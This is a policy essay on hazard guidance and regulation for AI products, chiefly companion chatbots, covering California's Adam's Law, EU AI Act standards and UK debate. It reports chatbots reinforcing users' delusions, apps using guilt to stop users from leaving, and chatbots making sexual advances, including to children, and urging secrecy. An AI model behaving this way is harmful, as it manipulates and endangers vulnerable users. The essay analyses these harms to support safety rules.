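| Harm | Worse or longer illness, abandoned treatment, or violence against someone in the delusion |
| People most exposed | People with a history of psychosis or mania, and isolated heavy users |
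| Strength of evidence | Moderate that chatbots reinforce false beliefs, weak that this causes psychosis |
| Controls | Training that does not reward agreement for its own sake; no automatic recall of delusional themes; suggestions to check the belief with someone the user trusts |
| Test and pass criterion | Simulate 500 users whose beliefs become steadily more extreme over 100 messages, and 500 with unusual but healthy beliefs or true stories. The chatbot endorses a delusion in at most 2% of the first group and treats the user as ill in at most 2% of the second |
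| Side effects of controls | The chatbot may insult religious users, spoil fiction or disbelieve someone who really has a stalker |

The test includes healthy users because a developer could otherwise pass by making the chatbot contradict everybody. OpenAI's experience suggests that training can change this behaviour quickly. On the company's difficult tests, a single update raised compliance in conversations about psychosis from 27% to 92%, though it is unknown whether fewer users became ill as a result.

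A pass criterion would also have to specify who grades the replies and which kind of measurement counts, because the results can differ. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65–80% reduction in replies that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports that experts who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found a 39–52% reduction.

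### Emotional dependence

Researchers have studied dependence more thoroughly than the other hazards, and their results are mixed. In the largest experiment, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

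On average, participants ended the study slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group, and these changes could have come from the season or the holidays. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is only a correlation, because people chose how long to talk, and loneliness may be a cause of heavier use, an effect of it, or both.

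The researchers did control the voice and the topics. At equal usage, people who talked to either voice became less dependent than people who typed. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier but less dependent than freely chosen topics did. Guidance written from intuition would probably have listed a human-like voice and intimate conversation as causes of dependence, but this trial gives little support for either. However, participants averaged only about five minutes a day and 72% had never used a companion chatbot, so the results may not apply to someone who spends every evening with one.

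Studies from 2026 come closer to ordinary companion use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. Only 439 of the initial 1,182 users answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, which helps only if their model of who dropped out is right. Even with a year of data, the study can't rule out that something else, such as a divorce, led people both to see fewer friends and to use the app more.

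Other findings suggest the opposite. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey that linked attachment to a chatbot with both greater well-being and a less clear sense of self.

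Dependence may therefore be harmless or even pleasant for many users but harmful for some. The guidance could focus on design features that exploit it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes an audit of six companion apps. When users said goodbye, five of the apps sent messages meant to keep them there, using tactics such as guilt or the fear of missing out. In an experiment, these tactics increased engagement. A company can remove such messages before researchers settle what causes loneliness.

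| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The app is designed to make users feel needed, guilty or unable to leave |
| Hazardous situation | A lonely user replaces time with other people by time with the chatbot, or the company changes or closes a companion on which the user depends |
| Harm | Isolation, distress, lost sleep, or spending the user can't afford |
| People most exposed | Heavy users, teenagers and people with few friends |
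| Strength of evidence | Strong that apps use such tactics, moderate that heavy use goes with dependence, weak that companions cause isolation |
| Controls | No guilt at goodbyes; no unprompted messages that ask the user to return; encouragement to see other people; several weeks' notice before a companion changes or closes |
| Test and pass criterion | In 1,000 simulated goodbyes, no reply tries to hold the user back. In a three-month trial, users of a new feature score at most 0.2 points higher for dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, than users without it |
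| Side effects of controls | Distress among people already attached, and less comfort for those who have nobody else |

The trial would need fairly large groups to tell a harmless feature from a harmful one. Dependence scores in the trial by Fang and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.73 after one week. If scores in a new trial varied as much, 400 users in each group would be enough to estimate the difference between groups to within about 0.1 points. The company would pass if the whole range, from 0.1 below the estimate to 0.1 above it, lay below 0.2. A large company could easily run this trial, but a start-up with 300 users could not, so the guidance might set only the goodbye test for small companies.

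Safety updates can have harmful side effects. Replika removed erotic roleplay in early 2023 after users complained about unwanted advances, then restored it for some users a month later. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one man told his Replika about problems with his wife and was "completely heartbroken" when it seemed not to listen. A sudden update can cause the same feeling in thousands of people on the same day. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which sorted teen-relevant Reddit discussions into 53 topics, describes how a platform's decisions can turn attachment into technical and financial dependence. For example, a teenager may keep paying because the companion's memories exist only in that app.

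### Sexual content with minors

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The app lets sexual or romantic characters talk to users without reliably knowing their age |
| Hazardous situation | A child uses an adult account, or a character on a child's account turns a conversation sexual |
| Harm | Sexual exploitation, distress, and a greater readiness to accept abuse from adults |
| People most exposed | Children under 16, and children whom nobody supervises online |
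| Strength of evidence | Strong that it happens, weak on how often and on the long-term effects |
| Controls | Age checks that do not rely on what the user types; no romantic characters for children or users of unknown age; a filter on the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages |
| Test and pass criterion | Adult testers run 3,000 scripted conversations from accounts marked as a child's or as of unknown age, and stop at the first romantic or sexual reply. There are no such replies, and no account gains adult features from a typed date of birth |
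| Side effects of controls | Adults give up some privacy, and teenagers may lose access to advice about sexual health or abuse |

Sexual misconduct was the second most common specific behaviour in the Replika study, after misinformation, with 1,678 excerpts. Many came from users who had told the chatbot to stop. Some users said they were underage, but the data can't show how many were. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about reports from parents, including some of chatbots with adult personas that pursued romantic relationships with children and told them to keep the relationships secret. CalMatters (2025) reports that leaked rules at Meta permitted "sensual" conversations with children.

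A public body does not need a trial before it acts here, because society already forbids adults to have such conversations with children and a company loses nothing legitimate by preventing them. More research could still improve the controls. An age check based on a photograph will mistake some 17-year-olds for adults and some young-looking adults for children, so the developer has to choose which error to make more often.

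### Residual risks, monitoring and revision

Under the guidance, each company would write down the risk that remains after its controls, in numbers where possible. In the earlier example, a detector that catches 95% of suicidal users would miss 75 people a week. If 200,000 children use a service and its age check mistakes 5% of them for adults, 10,000 children could use adult features. Such figures are uncomfortable to publish, but without them nobody can judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable or whether a better control is worth its cost.

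Monitoring would cover the controls as well as the harms. A company could track how many crisis flags its reviewers confirm, how long urgent cases wait, how many parents have linked an account and how many alerts reach them. It should also look at outside tests. In October 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

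Monitoring reduces users' privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that companies may end up keeping sensitive information about users' mental health. The guidance could recommend that companies keep counts rather than transcripts, except in serious cases.

The public body would revise the document when

- a new feature becomes common, such as companions that telephone their users;
- nearly every product passes a test, so that it no longer tells good ones from bad;
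- someone comes to harm in a way that no entry describes;
- a new study changes the strength of evidence for a hazard.

A year-long trial comparing regular companion users with people who had stopped would meet the last condition. If the trial showed that the entry on dependence was too alarming, the public body should weaken the entry.

### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

California has come closer than most governments to writing rules for companion chatbots. Its law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and have a protocol for responding to suicidal users of any age. They must use "evidence-based methods" to detect suicidal thoughts, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law does not specify which methods qualify.

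In 2025, legislators passed both SB 243 and a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have banned companion chatbots for children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful behaviour such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he feared it might lead to "a total ban" on minors' use of the chatbots (Tech Policy Press' *Newsom sides with tech lobby in AI companion standoff*). His objection has some force, since even 3,000 conversations without harmful behaviour do not prove that a chatbot is incapable of it.

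Common Sense Media, which had sponsored that bill, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. The two halted the measure after other child safety groups objected, and legislators used it as a basis for SB 1119. They named the law Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 with OpenAI's support. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027.

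*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) calls it the only American law that requires operators of companion chatbots both to assess risks to children and to undergo independent child safety audits.

### What Adam's Law requires

The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, defines four kinds of *covered harm* from a child's use of a companion chatbot:

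- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child";
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

Before an operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, it must assess these risks and take reasonable measures against any it finds. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each covered harm and describe the methods. The operator must cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and name any child safety experts who helped it develop new methods. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it did nothing more. One assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots.

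Earlier drafts of the bill would also have required operators to estimate the likelihood of each harm every year, and to consider children's ages, known vulnerabilities and data from actual use. According to the versions on CalMatters' bill tracker, legislators removed the duty to assess likelihood, along with a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk. An operator can therefore comply without estimating how probable any harm is, although safety engineers define risk as a combination of probability and severity.

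The law is more specific about controls. It has 14 categories of behaviour that an operator must take reasonable measures to prevent with children, as well as default settings that only a parent can change. Compared with the four illustrative entries, it looks like this:

| Hazard | What the law requires for children | What the operator has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to respond to a suicidal user | A referral to a crisis service and, if the threat is credible and imminent, either an alert to a linked parent or a direct connection to a crisis line | How to detect the threat, and how many misses are acceptable |
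| Reinforcement of delusions | No specific duty; the nearest is to prevent excessive praise or flattery | Whether agreeing with a false belief is covered at all |
| Emotional dependence | Memory of past conversations and push notifications off by default, limits of one hour a session and two hours a day, and measures against encouraging emotional reliance | How to measure dependence, and whether these limits reduce it |
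| Sexual content with minors | Age checks, or the children's protections for everyone, and measures against obscene material and romantic interest | How to test the filters |

When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the final text lets operators offer the crisis line instead of alerting parents. If an operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. Some news reports simplified this rule. Lecher, for example, writes that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

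An independent auditor will check whether the operator has set up and followed policies to meet these requirements. The first audit is due by January 2029, or before the chatbot's public release if that is later, with another every two years. An update that increases the risk to children needs an audit before release. The operator sends a summary of the audit to the state's attorney general and publishes a shorter one. The law contains two versions of the audit rules, only one of which has its own rules on auditors' independence. Which version applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect.

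Operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from the audit until 2032. This exemption probably covers most companies that sell only companion chatbots. They still have to do the risk assessment, and they are the most likely to need help with it.

An auditor can check that an operator tested its controls, but the law doesn't define what result counts as a pass. Two operators could test the same hazard in different ways, meet different standards and both comply. Guidance like the example could supply the hazards and tests missing from the law, and the duty to cite relevant research would give operators a reason to use it.

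### Objections from industry and children's advocates

The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) called an early version of the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless legislators amended it. According to the committee's July analysis, the chamber's coalition thought the standard of psychological harm to a "reasonable child" was almost impossible to interpret, because children differ so much in maturity and resilience. It also considered annual assessments and audits too burdensome, and a proposed ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies too subjective.

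Legislators addressed several of these objections by replacing annual assessments with assessments before release, making audits less frequent and removing punitive damages. They also replaced the sycophancy rule with one on praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", which is hardly easier to apply, and kept the reference to a "reasonable child". A hazard entry could help by explaining, for example, that a child who cries when a story ends has not suffered severe harm, while one who stops going to school to stay with a chatbot may have.

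TechNet, another industry group, objected that the time limits would also apply to a 17-year-old who uses a general assistant for schoolwork. This criticism seems fair. A parent can raise the limit, but that doesn't help a teenager without a linked parent account. Guidance could apply the limit only to social conversation, but companies would then have to distinguish it from schoolwork, and teenagers would quickly learn to label their social conversations as homework.

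Children's advocates disagreed about the bill. Common Sense Media supported it, while the Children's Advocacy Institute opposed it in the spring, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*. By July the institute was offering to support it if legislators added parts of a New York bill based on AB 1064. A teachers' union wanted to ban companions from simulating any friendship or affection with children. The final law bans simulated romance and encouragement of emotional reliance, but it still allows a chatbot to act as a child's friend.

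The evidence does not settle that dispute. The trial by Fang and colleagues included only adults, and accounts on Reddit can't show what would have happened to the same teenagers without a companion. Advocates of a ban can reasonably reply that nobody should expose millions of children to companions to find out. As a compromise, guidance could allow friendly characters for teenagers only if the company tests whether the characters cause dependence and publishes the results.

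Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, wanted the law to protect users of all ages. Legislators refused, so an operator that checks ages owes adults little beyond what SB 243 already required. But adults are at risk too, as the case of Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, shows. Hazard guidance for companion chatbots would cover adults as well, with different controls where they have a right to make their own choices. A two-hour limit would be hard to justify for a 40-year-old, but a chatbot should detect when a user of any age is suicidal.

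## Who would write the guidance and keep it current

Whoever writes guidance for companion chatbots has to know what goes wrong with them and get developers to take the advice seriously. Regulators, standards bodies, groups of developers, professional societies, independent institutes and insurers have all published some kind of safety advice. They differ in what they can find out and whom they answer to.

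### Six possible authors

The ratings here are rough judgements, and a well-run organisation could do better than its row suggests.

| Author | Incident data | Technical knowledge | Independence | Legitimacy | Speed | Power to secure use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Good if reporting is compulsory | Mixed | Good | Good | Slow | Strong |
| Standards body | Poor | Good | Mixed | Mixed | Slow | Strong if the law refers to the standard |
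| Group of developers | Good for members' products | Very good | Poor | Poor | Fast | Strong over members only |
| Professional society | Some, from members' work | Good on people, weaker on models | Good | Mixed | Medium | Weak |
| Independent institute | Depends on companies' cooperation | Good | Good | Mixed | Fast | Weak |
| Insurer | Good once claims build up | Mixed | Mixed | Poor | Medium | Strong over customers |

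A *regulator* can demand information that companies would rather keep to themselves. FDA's scientists could consult unpublished reports when they compiled the food tables. A regulator also answers to elected politicians and can inspect a company that ignores its advice. But a regulator can be slow to finish its guidance, as with the food tables, which have been a draft for ten years.

A *standards body* brings together people who build the products, and the three-position switch in the robot standard reflects what they know. But the body usually has no right to see accident reports, and some members work for companies that would have to pay for a stricter requirement.

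*Developers* would often be the first to hear of a new fault. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. If such a group wrote hazard guidance, its members would choose which hazards of their own products to publish. Small companies that sell companion apps would have little say in the guidance and little reason to follow it.

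The American Psychological Association, a professional society, issued an advisory on chatbots and wellness apps in November 2025. Psychologists see patients whom a chatbot may have harmed, but they can't search the developer's logs to find out how often the same thing happened to other people.

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of government but independent of the developers whose models it tests. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises its expertise but points out that it is not a regulator. The institute relies on voluntary cooperation, so it may not see new models before release or hear about incidents. Such bodies can work quickly. OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, produced its first list of the ten main risks of language model applications within a few months in 2023, though nobody is required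 to use it.

*Insurers* have a direct interest in fewer accidents. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which in 2012 introduced a crash test in which a quarter of the car's front hits the barrier. Only three of the first 11 models tested did well, and carmakers redesigned their cars. Insurers of AI have far fewer claims to learn from, and they care most about harms that lead to claims. A lonely user who stops seeing friends, for example, is unlikely to file one. An insurer can also exclude AI from its policies instead of helping to make it safer.

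The best arrangement would probably divide the work. An institute could draft the hazards and tests quickly, using evidence from developers and professional societies. A regulator could then decide what the guidance includes and publish it under its own name, and a standards body could take over the parts that had stopped changing. The weak point is incident data, because the institute can only use incident reports if somebody has the power to collect them.

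### How a European harmonised standard is made

The EU has the most elaborate system for turning a safety law into technical detail. Since 1985, many of its product laws have stated only the essential requirements and left the rest to *harmonised standards*, which private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, the work belongs to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026, in reply to questions from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For AI it works like this:

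1. The Commission sends a request that lists the legal requirements to cover. It made the request for AI in 2023 and amended it in 2025.
2. Experts whom the national standards bodies have appointed write a draft. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they don't write any of the text.
3. The Commission looks at the draft before it goes any further.
4. In a public enquiry, anyone can comment through a national standards body, and the national bodies vote.
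5. The committee deals with the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a final vote.
6. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request.
7. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it says it cannot interfere with the technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

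The Commission's criteria for the check in step 6 would also suit hazard guidance. Under these criteria, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. About a dozen officials applied the criteria to all the draft AI standards in February 2025, and one of the main problems was the level of detail in the technical requirements. A committee working only on CV screeners would find this easier, because it could specify the sample CVs.

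### What presumption of conformity gives a provider

Without a cited standard, a company that sells a CV screener in the EU has to work out what the AI Act's general wording requires and persuade the authorities that it has done enough. If the company follows a cited standard, the authorities have to presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that this *presumption of conformity* shifts the burden of proof, so the authorities have to show that the company does not comply.

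The company may still choose another method, but it would then have to justify that choice. Most companies would rather follow a document that the authorities have accepted in advance, so a voluntary standard can have nearly the force of a rule.

The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard covers. EN 18286, the first standard for the AI Act, deals with quality management, meaning how a company organises, documents and checks its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it mainly to Article 17 of the Act. A company could follow EN 18286 fully and still have to prove that it had managed the risk of rejecting qualified women. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements, so a company can see which requirements it still has to address.

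Codes of practice do not give this presumption, not even the one the Commission has endorsed for general-purpose models. Hazard guidance would give it only if a harmonised standard incorporated the guidance. This is not currently possible for companion chatbots, because the Commission requested standards only for high-risk systems and these chatbots are not a listed high-risk use.

### JTC 21's delays and timetable

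The Commission's 2023 request set a deadline of April 2025, which JTC 21 missed. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional shortcut. If a draft passed its public enquiry, the national bodies would skip the final vote, and the committee would leave the comments for the next version.

EN 18286 could not use the shortcut because its draft failed the enquiry. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the enquiry closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments. Too few national bodies voted in favour, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The committee therefore had to deal with the comments and hold the vote. The vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *EN 18286* (2026). Digital Policy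 Alert, a database of digital regulation, reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July and became applicable on 14 October, following the Commission's decision to cite it. That was over three years after the original request.

The failed enquiry delayed the standard by several months, but it also shows that the national bodies do not approve everything the committee sends them. Under the shortcut, a narrow vote in favour could have given legal force to a text with hundreds of unresolved objections.

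The other main standards are further behind:

| Standard | Subject | Progress reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | With the Commission in February; draft edition dated June |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | With the Commission in February; draft edition dated July |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Almost ready for the Commission in February |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft edition dated July |
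| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias and the quality of datasets | Due to reach the Commission by mid-June |

In February, prEN 18229-1 was supposed to cover transparency and human oversight as well as logging. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) lists a July edition with only logging in its title.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, delaying the duties for standalone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Mills gives August 2028 as the other new date for high-risk systems. JTC 21 therefore has about a year to finish the standards if companies are to have them before the first of those dates, and companies also need time to apply them.

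If the standards fail, the Commission can write *common specifications*, which are its own technical rules and also give a presumption of conformity. In February it had no plans to do so but was considering guidance to fill the gaps. It has since proposed faster procedures for all European standards, aiming to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four, according to the Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Four years would still be longer than the time from ChatGPT's first release to the autumn of 2026.

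None of these standards describes the hazards of a particular type of AI system. The closest document in the committee's programme is a checklist for AI risk management, one of 35 documents that Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists as in development. Judging by its title, the checklist would cover AI in general.

### Product standards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU is trying the type-by-type approach in another law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks. In early 2025, the Commission requested 41 standards to support it. Fifteen are general, and the other 26 each cover a category of product, such as browsers, password managers, operating systems, routers or internet-connected toys. The deadline for the product standards was 30 October 2026.

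None of the 26 standards had been published by then. The first standard of any kind for the Act appeared on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. So the scheme is not yet evidence that standards bodies can write standards for each type of software on schedule.

But it is weak evidence against the idea, because the general AI standards were much later. The first cybersecurity standard took less than two years from the request, compared with more than three for the first AI standard. One standard from each programme is too few for a firm comparison, and security engineers had decades of work to build on. A better test would be how many of the 26 exist when the Act's main duties begin in December 2027, and whether a router maker finds the router standard more useful than the general ones.

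Guidance for AI would have to decide which category each system belongs to. The Act assigns a product to a category by its *core functionality*, so a browser that can also store passwords is still a browser. This limits how many standards apply to each product, but it would work badly for a general assistant. Companionship is not its core function, so the rule would exclude it from guidance on companionship even if a million people treated it as a friend.

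### Who may decide what risk to rights is acceptable

Engineers can measure a robot arm's speed and a committee can agree on a limit without much political argument, but it is much less obvious who should decide how often a CV screener may wrongly reject women. Pouget and Zuhdi propose that the Commission set the thresholds for such risks, since a private standards body has no mandate to settle questions of value.

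Even the choice of measure involves a value judgement, though a committee could present it as a technical detail. Suppose a screener puts forward 10% of male applicants and 7% of equally qualified women. It passes if the rule allows a gap of five percentage points. American regulators have used a different rule of thumb since 1978, under which women's success rate would have to be at least four-fifths of men's. The screener fails that test, because 7% is only 70% of 10%.

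There is a good case for letting the Commission make such decisions. It is accountable to the European Parliament, and it could set the numbers in common specifications. It could also publish its reasons, which is harder for a committee whose text is a compromise among many national delegations. But the Commission wants European AI companies to succeed, and its officials may know less than the committee about what a screener can achieve. The Commission could reasonably decide how large a gap is acceptable and leave the committee to work out how to measure it.

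Some critics go further and argue that no standard can certify compliance with fundamental rights. A court hearing a discrimination case looks at what happened to a particular person, why it happened and whether it was justified. A hiring screener can have equal success rates for men and women overall and still reject one applicant because she took a year's maternity leave, so those averages can't show that she was treated lawfully.

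This argument is a convincing objection to a certificate that claims too much, but not to testing. A maker is less likely to discriminate if it checks how its screener treats career breaks, even if a court makes the final decision. The draft standard on risk management already covers fundamental rights and includes methods for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A sensible certificate would confirm that the maker had run the tests and acted on the results, without describing the product as "compliant with fundamental rights".

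The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management, could support the AI Act's requirement for quality management. It decided against this, partly because "risk" has a different meaning in each document. In ISO's management standards, risk is broadly the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to other people. A company could lower its risk in ISO's sense by making it harder for rejected applicants to sue, without reducing the harm to those applicants.

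For the most capable models, the first dispute is over which hazards to assess, before anyone sets a threshold. A developer may argue convincingly in its safety case that a model cannot help someone make a biological weapon, yet not address emotional dependence or job losses. If the developer chooses the hazards, the public can be exposed to risks it would not have accepted, even if the argument is sound. If a public body wrote the guidance, outsiders could at least challenge the choice of hazards.

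### Industry influence, closed meetings and paid drafts

In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about how the AI standards were being written. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work, and asked for public minutes, the names of the experts' employers, and the names of the clients that consultants represented.

The Commission replied that a survey had found civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts to make up more than half of the committee. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, according to the ETUC newsletter, only 146 of the 195 people eligible answered the survey. If just over half of those, say 74, came from outside industry and all 49 who didn't answer worked for companies, the share from outside industry would be 38%. The true share may well lie between that and the survey's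 figure, but nobody outside the committee can check, because the Commission has no list of the experts' employers.

The number of participants from each group is also a poor measure of influence, since, as Gornet found, large companies have more time and money for the work. The EU gives ANEC, which represents consumers, an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on all standards, from toys to AI. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and a small-business organisation leads the group that drafts the risk management standard. But the Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

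The Commission rejected applying its own expert-group rules, which bar people with conflicts of interest, saying this would exclude the AI providers whose technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a fair objection to a ban, but publishing experts' employers would not exclude anyone. The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission, is more open about whom its leaders represent. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Forum elected one co-chair for non-commercial interests and one for commercial interests in November, and names both co-chairs and their employers.

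Access to the texts is another problem. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling applies only once a standard has been cited, so it does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. On that view, people gain the right to read a standard only when it is too late to influence that version.

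Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, but copies of the drafts can be expensive. DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft on risk management from €173.40 (DIN, 2026) and the draft on quality management from €149.80 (DIN, 2026). Buying all the drafts might be a burden for a parents' group, though hardly for a bank. ETSI, a European standards body that is writing many of the product standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, lets anyone download its finished standards for free, and FDA's food tables are free too. Hazard guidance should also be free, since the developers who most need it may be students or two-person companies.

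The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she suggested greater transparency and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for it, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). These are only suggestions, so JTC 21's minutes remain closed unless the standards bodies change their rules.

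### The British debate in November 2026

The UK has no law specifically for the most capable AI models, and its politicians are debating whether AI should have to pass safety checks before release, as many physical products do. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November. It identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, and several of them concern things that product safety law normally provides:

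- a definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable;
- evidence of safety before release;
- independent checks of what companies say about safety;
- compulsory reports of incidents;
- a power to restrict or stop a product.

The committee wants Parliament to consider a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside targeted rules for known risks. It says researchers and companies can inform the decision about how much risk is acceptable, but that the decision "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Pouget and Zuhdi take a similar view of the Commission's role.

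Product-style testing is easier to imagine for a companion chatbot than for the models the committee is mainly concerned with. A testing laboratory could run the same conversations about suicide on every companion app and fail any app that encourages suicide. The committee notes that frontier AI can serve many purposes. A general assistant would therefore need the tests for every type of system it belongs to, and hazard guidance could supply those tests.

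It is not clear which British body would write the guidance. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found in September that many regulators deal with some AI harms but that no single body coordinates them. The MHRA could write guidance for scribes and Ofcom for some chatbots, but a general assistant that does both jobs might be covered by neither. The committee also objects that developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The guidance would have to specify which controls the developer is responsible for, or a hospital could be responsible for a fault that only the developer can fix.

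Neither report has changed the law. Britain has limited influence over developers, since most of the leading ones are American or Chinese. But it can set conditions for products sold in the UK. A developer that adds a test for one country may find it simplest to use the same test for the others.

### Reporting, revision and withdrawal

Whoever writes the guidance needs to hear about accidents to keep it current. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, which will help with CV screeners but not with most companion chatbots. From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require chatbot operators to tell the state how often they referred users to crisis services. Those counts will be useful, but they leave out the cases where an operator should have referred a user and didn't.

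People other than providers should therefore report too. A pharmacist may notice the allergy missing from a scribe's note, and a parent may find the messages on a child's phone. They could fill in a very short form with the product, what happened, and who was or might have been hurt. The public body would then ask the provider for the technical details. Reports of near misses matter as much as reports of injuries, but companies are more likely to report near misses if the regulator agrees not to punish them for honest reports.

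A death that no entry in the guidance explains should trigger a review at once. For less serious harms, the body needs a rule for telling a real change from chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one hazard usually leads to four reports a month. If nothing has changed and the reports are independent, ten or more will arrive in about one month in 120. Ten reports would therefore be a reasonable trigger for an investigation, but not for an automatic revision, because a body that watched 50 such hazards would have about five false alarms a year, and a newspaper story can double the number of reports without any change in the product.

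Different parts of the guidance also go out of date at different speeds. Hazards tend to outlast the tests for them, so the body could review the tests every quarter, the controls every year and the scope only when products change. It could then replace a test without reopening the whole document or waiting six years. Ratings that depend on a model's limits, like some of OpenAI's for Codex, would need checking after every major release.

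Outdated advice can do more harm than no advice. Suppose the guidance recommends a daily time limit for teenagers, and a trial then finds that they respond by moving to apps with no crisis detector. The body should publish a dated notice that withdraws the recommendation and explains why, and what developers should do about products already in use. If it simply deleted the recommendation, developers who had already built the limit would not know it had been withdrawn. The body should also keep the old version available, marked as withdrawn, because a court may need to know what the advice was on the day a product was sold.

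It would be safer to keep an overdue entry in force, with a warning that states when it was last reviewed, than to let it expire automatically. If an entry on suicide lapsed because the body was short of staff, a developer might conclude that the hazard no longer existed.

Withdrawn advice also survives in other documents, as FDA's process tables do in its chapter on hazard analysis. Old entries in AI guidance would remain in training courses, company templates and the language models that developers use to draft their analyses. If each entry had a permanent number, software could check a developer's hazard analysis against the current list every night and flag any entries that the body had changed or withdrawn.

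## How developers would use hazard guidance

Hazard guidance would be most useful to small companies that have no safety engineer. Suppose a company with eight employees sells schools a maths tutoring chatbot for pupils aged 11 to 16. The company rents a general-purpose model from a larger developer to explain methods and decide what each pupil should study next. It has added a memory of each pupil's mistakes and a weekly email to parents. No public body has published guidance for tutoring chatbots, so the entries and numbers in this example are invented.

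### From the guidance to a hazard analysis

The company first works out which guidance applies. It needs the document on tutors and, because its product remembers pupils, the module on memory. It decides it doesn't yet need the guidance for companion chatbots. But some pupils may start to treat the tutor as a friend, so the company will count the late-night conversations that have nothing to do with maths.

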